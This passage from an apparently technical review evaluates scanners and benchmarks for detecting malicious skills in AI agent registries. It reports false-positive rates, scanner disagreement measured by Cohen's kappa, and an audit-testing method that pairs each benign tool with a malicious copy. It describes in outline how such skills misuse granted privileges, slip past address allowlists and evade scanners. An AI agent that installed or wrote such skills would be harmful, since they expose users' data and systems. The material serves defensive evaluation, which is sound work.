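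The mix of attacks also affects how scanners rank. In *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal ranks near the bottom on the whole benchmark but at the top on the skills collected from real registries, and its recall differs by 66 percentage points between the two. Two accounts had published 81% of those real skills, so much of VirusTotal's apparent success comes from detecting a single campaign.

### Detectors on unfamiliar sources

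A detector can score well on a benchmark by learning what each source's skills look like, not what makes a skill malicious. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, tested for this with 9,740 skills from their merged datasets. They trained simple classifiers that score a skill by the words or character sequences in its instructions. In one test they split the skills at random, so skills from the same source appeared in both training and testing. In another they kept three sources out of training and used them for testing.

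The best classifier flagged 9.4% of benign skills in the random test. On the unfamiliar sources, it flagged 340 of 545 benign skills (62.4%) and missed 37 of 839 malicious ones (4.4%). The low miss rate is not very impressive, because the classifier flagged 83% of all skills in that test. It seems to have treated an unfamiliar writing style as a sign of malice. Balancing the training data reduced the false-positive rate to 43.3%, which is still far too high for most uses.

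Wang and colleagues ran three existing scanners on the same skills.

| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best text classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The scanners received only each skill's main text, so they could not find attacks in scripts. This probably explains part of their poor recall. *SKILLLITE* reports that SkillSpector, run without its language model on complete packages from MalSkillBench, caught 47.8% of attacks.

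SkillFortify's false-alarm rate depends heavily on where the benign skills come from. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, the paper that introduced it, reports no false alarms on 270 benign skills. The author generated those skills to contain nothing malicious and acknowledges that real skills would be a harder test because they often run programs and use the network. In the test by Wang and colleagues, which used the same severity threshold, SkillFortify flagged 272 of 455 benign skills from another source and none of the 90 from SkillFortify's own benchmark.

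Wang and colleagues also removed 34 skills that some sources had labelled malicious and others benign, and they excluded suspicious and dual-use cases from the malicious class. Their benchmark, like the two-class version of SkillTrustBench, therefore mostly tests undisputed cases.

### Why automated labels cannot settle a dispute

It is tempting to settle the disputed cases by asking several scanners and taking the majority view. Koc and colleagues provide good evidence against this. They measured agreement between ClawHub's three scanners with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

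κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means that two scanners agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. VirusTotal and the static scanner gave the same answer on 87.4% of the skills, but their kappa is only 0.054. Both scanners rarely flag anything, and two unrelated scanners that flagged equally few skills would agree on 86.7%. No pair of scanners had a kappa above 0.082.

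The scanners check for different problems, so low agreement doesn't show that they are bad. For the same reason, one scanner not reporting a problem is very weak evidence against another's finding. In a majority vote, two scanners that never checked for a problem would outvote one that correctly found it.

ClawHub's final verdicts can't settle these cases either, because the language model that produced them received the scanners' results as input. For 50 of the 206 skills that the model labelled malicious, no scanner had flagged anything, and the model relied on other information, such as the skill's origin. The model reported high confidence in 87.1% of its verdicts, but its own confidence is not independent evidence that they are correct.

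A detector that learned from these verdicts would copy the model's mistakes, and testing it against the same verdicts would count those mistakes as correct. Koc and colleagues suggest having people label a set of skills that includes extra cases where scanners disagree. An audit team can do something similar with its own decisions, on a much smaller scale.

### A test for an audit team

The team needs malicious and benign tools with the same privileges, because otherwise an auditor could do well just by blocking the powerful ones. Gao and colleagues built 60 such pairs of skills from published datasets. Both skills in a pair have the same task, permissions and test environment, and in many pairs the malicious skill is the benign one with a few harmful lines added.

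One study reports separate rates for malicious skills let through and benign skills blocked, because blocking everything or allowing everything would eliminate one kind of error. A fixed list of approved addresses let 75% of the attempted attacks through. The study's own system, which also checks each message's content, made no errors of either kind in the reported runs. But each test task specified exactly who should receive the result and what it should contain, and real requests are often much vaguer.

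A team can build its own pairs from legitimate tools that need considerable access, such as a backup skill or a password manager. It then makes a harmful copy of each tool that uses the same privileges for a purpose the task does not require. The copies should use only dummy data and contact only a server the team controls. The test should also include tools that are vulnerable or over-privileged but not malicious, because most benchmarks leave these out.

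No auditor should receive both tools from a pair, because comparing them would reveal the answer. Some pairs should come from sources that nobody consulted when writing the audit rules. For a few approved tools, the team should later change a file or a page that the tool fetches, and check whether anyone reopens the decision.

The pairs test the audit on cases where the team knows the answer. To check real decisions, a second reviewer should examine a random sample of downgrades without seeing the first decision, the reasons for it or the tool author's name. The sample should also include findings that the first auditor kept, so that the reviewer can't assume every case was a downgrade. For some cases the reviewer should gather new evidence, because two people who read the same incomplete log are likely to make the same mistake. A third person can settle disagreements.

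If the second reviewer finds no errors in n randomly chosen downgrades, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. With 60 reviews, the limit is 5%, so a team that made 2,000 downgrades a year could have 100 wrong ones. With 300 reviews, the limit is 1%, or 20 wrong downgrades. The team can sample high-severity findings more heavily, but it should then report their error rate separately.

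When the team compares two procedures, for example by testing a new downgrade rule on 100 pairs, it should also count wrong blocks and wrong clearances separately.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benign tools wrongly blocked (of 100) | 30 | 12 |
| Malicious tools wrongly cleared (of 100) | 4 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 89% |

Accuracy improves, but wrong clearances rise from 4 to 10. If malicious skills are as rare as Liu and colleagues found, the new rule avoids about 1,900 wrong blocks for each extra attack it lets through, which many hubs would accept. At the share of malicious skills that Koi found on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, it avoids only about 22. The same change could be sensible for one hub and reckless for another, and accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. The team should also repeat the test before relying on it, because the rise in wrong clearances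 could be due to chance.

Tests of the audit should separately count the cases it refers to a person, because an automated audit that referred every difficult case would make very few errors of either kind but leave most of the work to the reviewers.

When the team finds a wrong clearance, it should search its records for other downgrades that relied on the same reason or the same kind of evidence. If an auditor cleared one package because its installation step was harmless, they may well have cleared others for that reason, so the team should reopen those decisions first.
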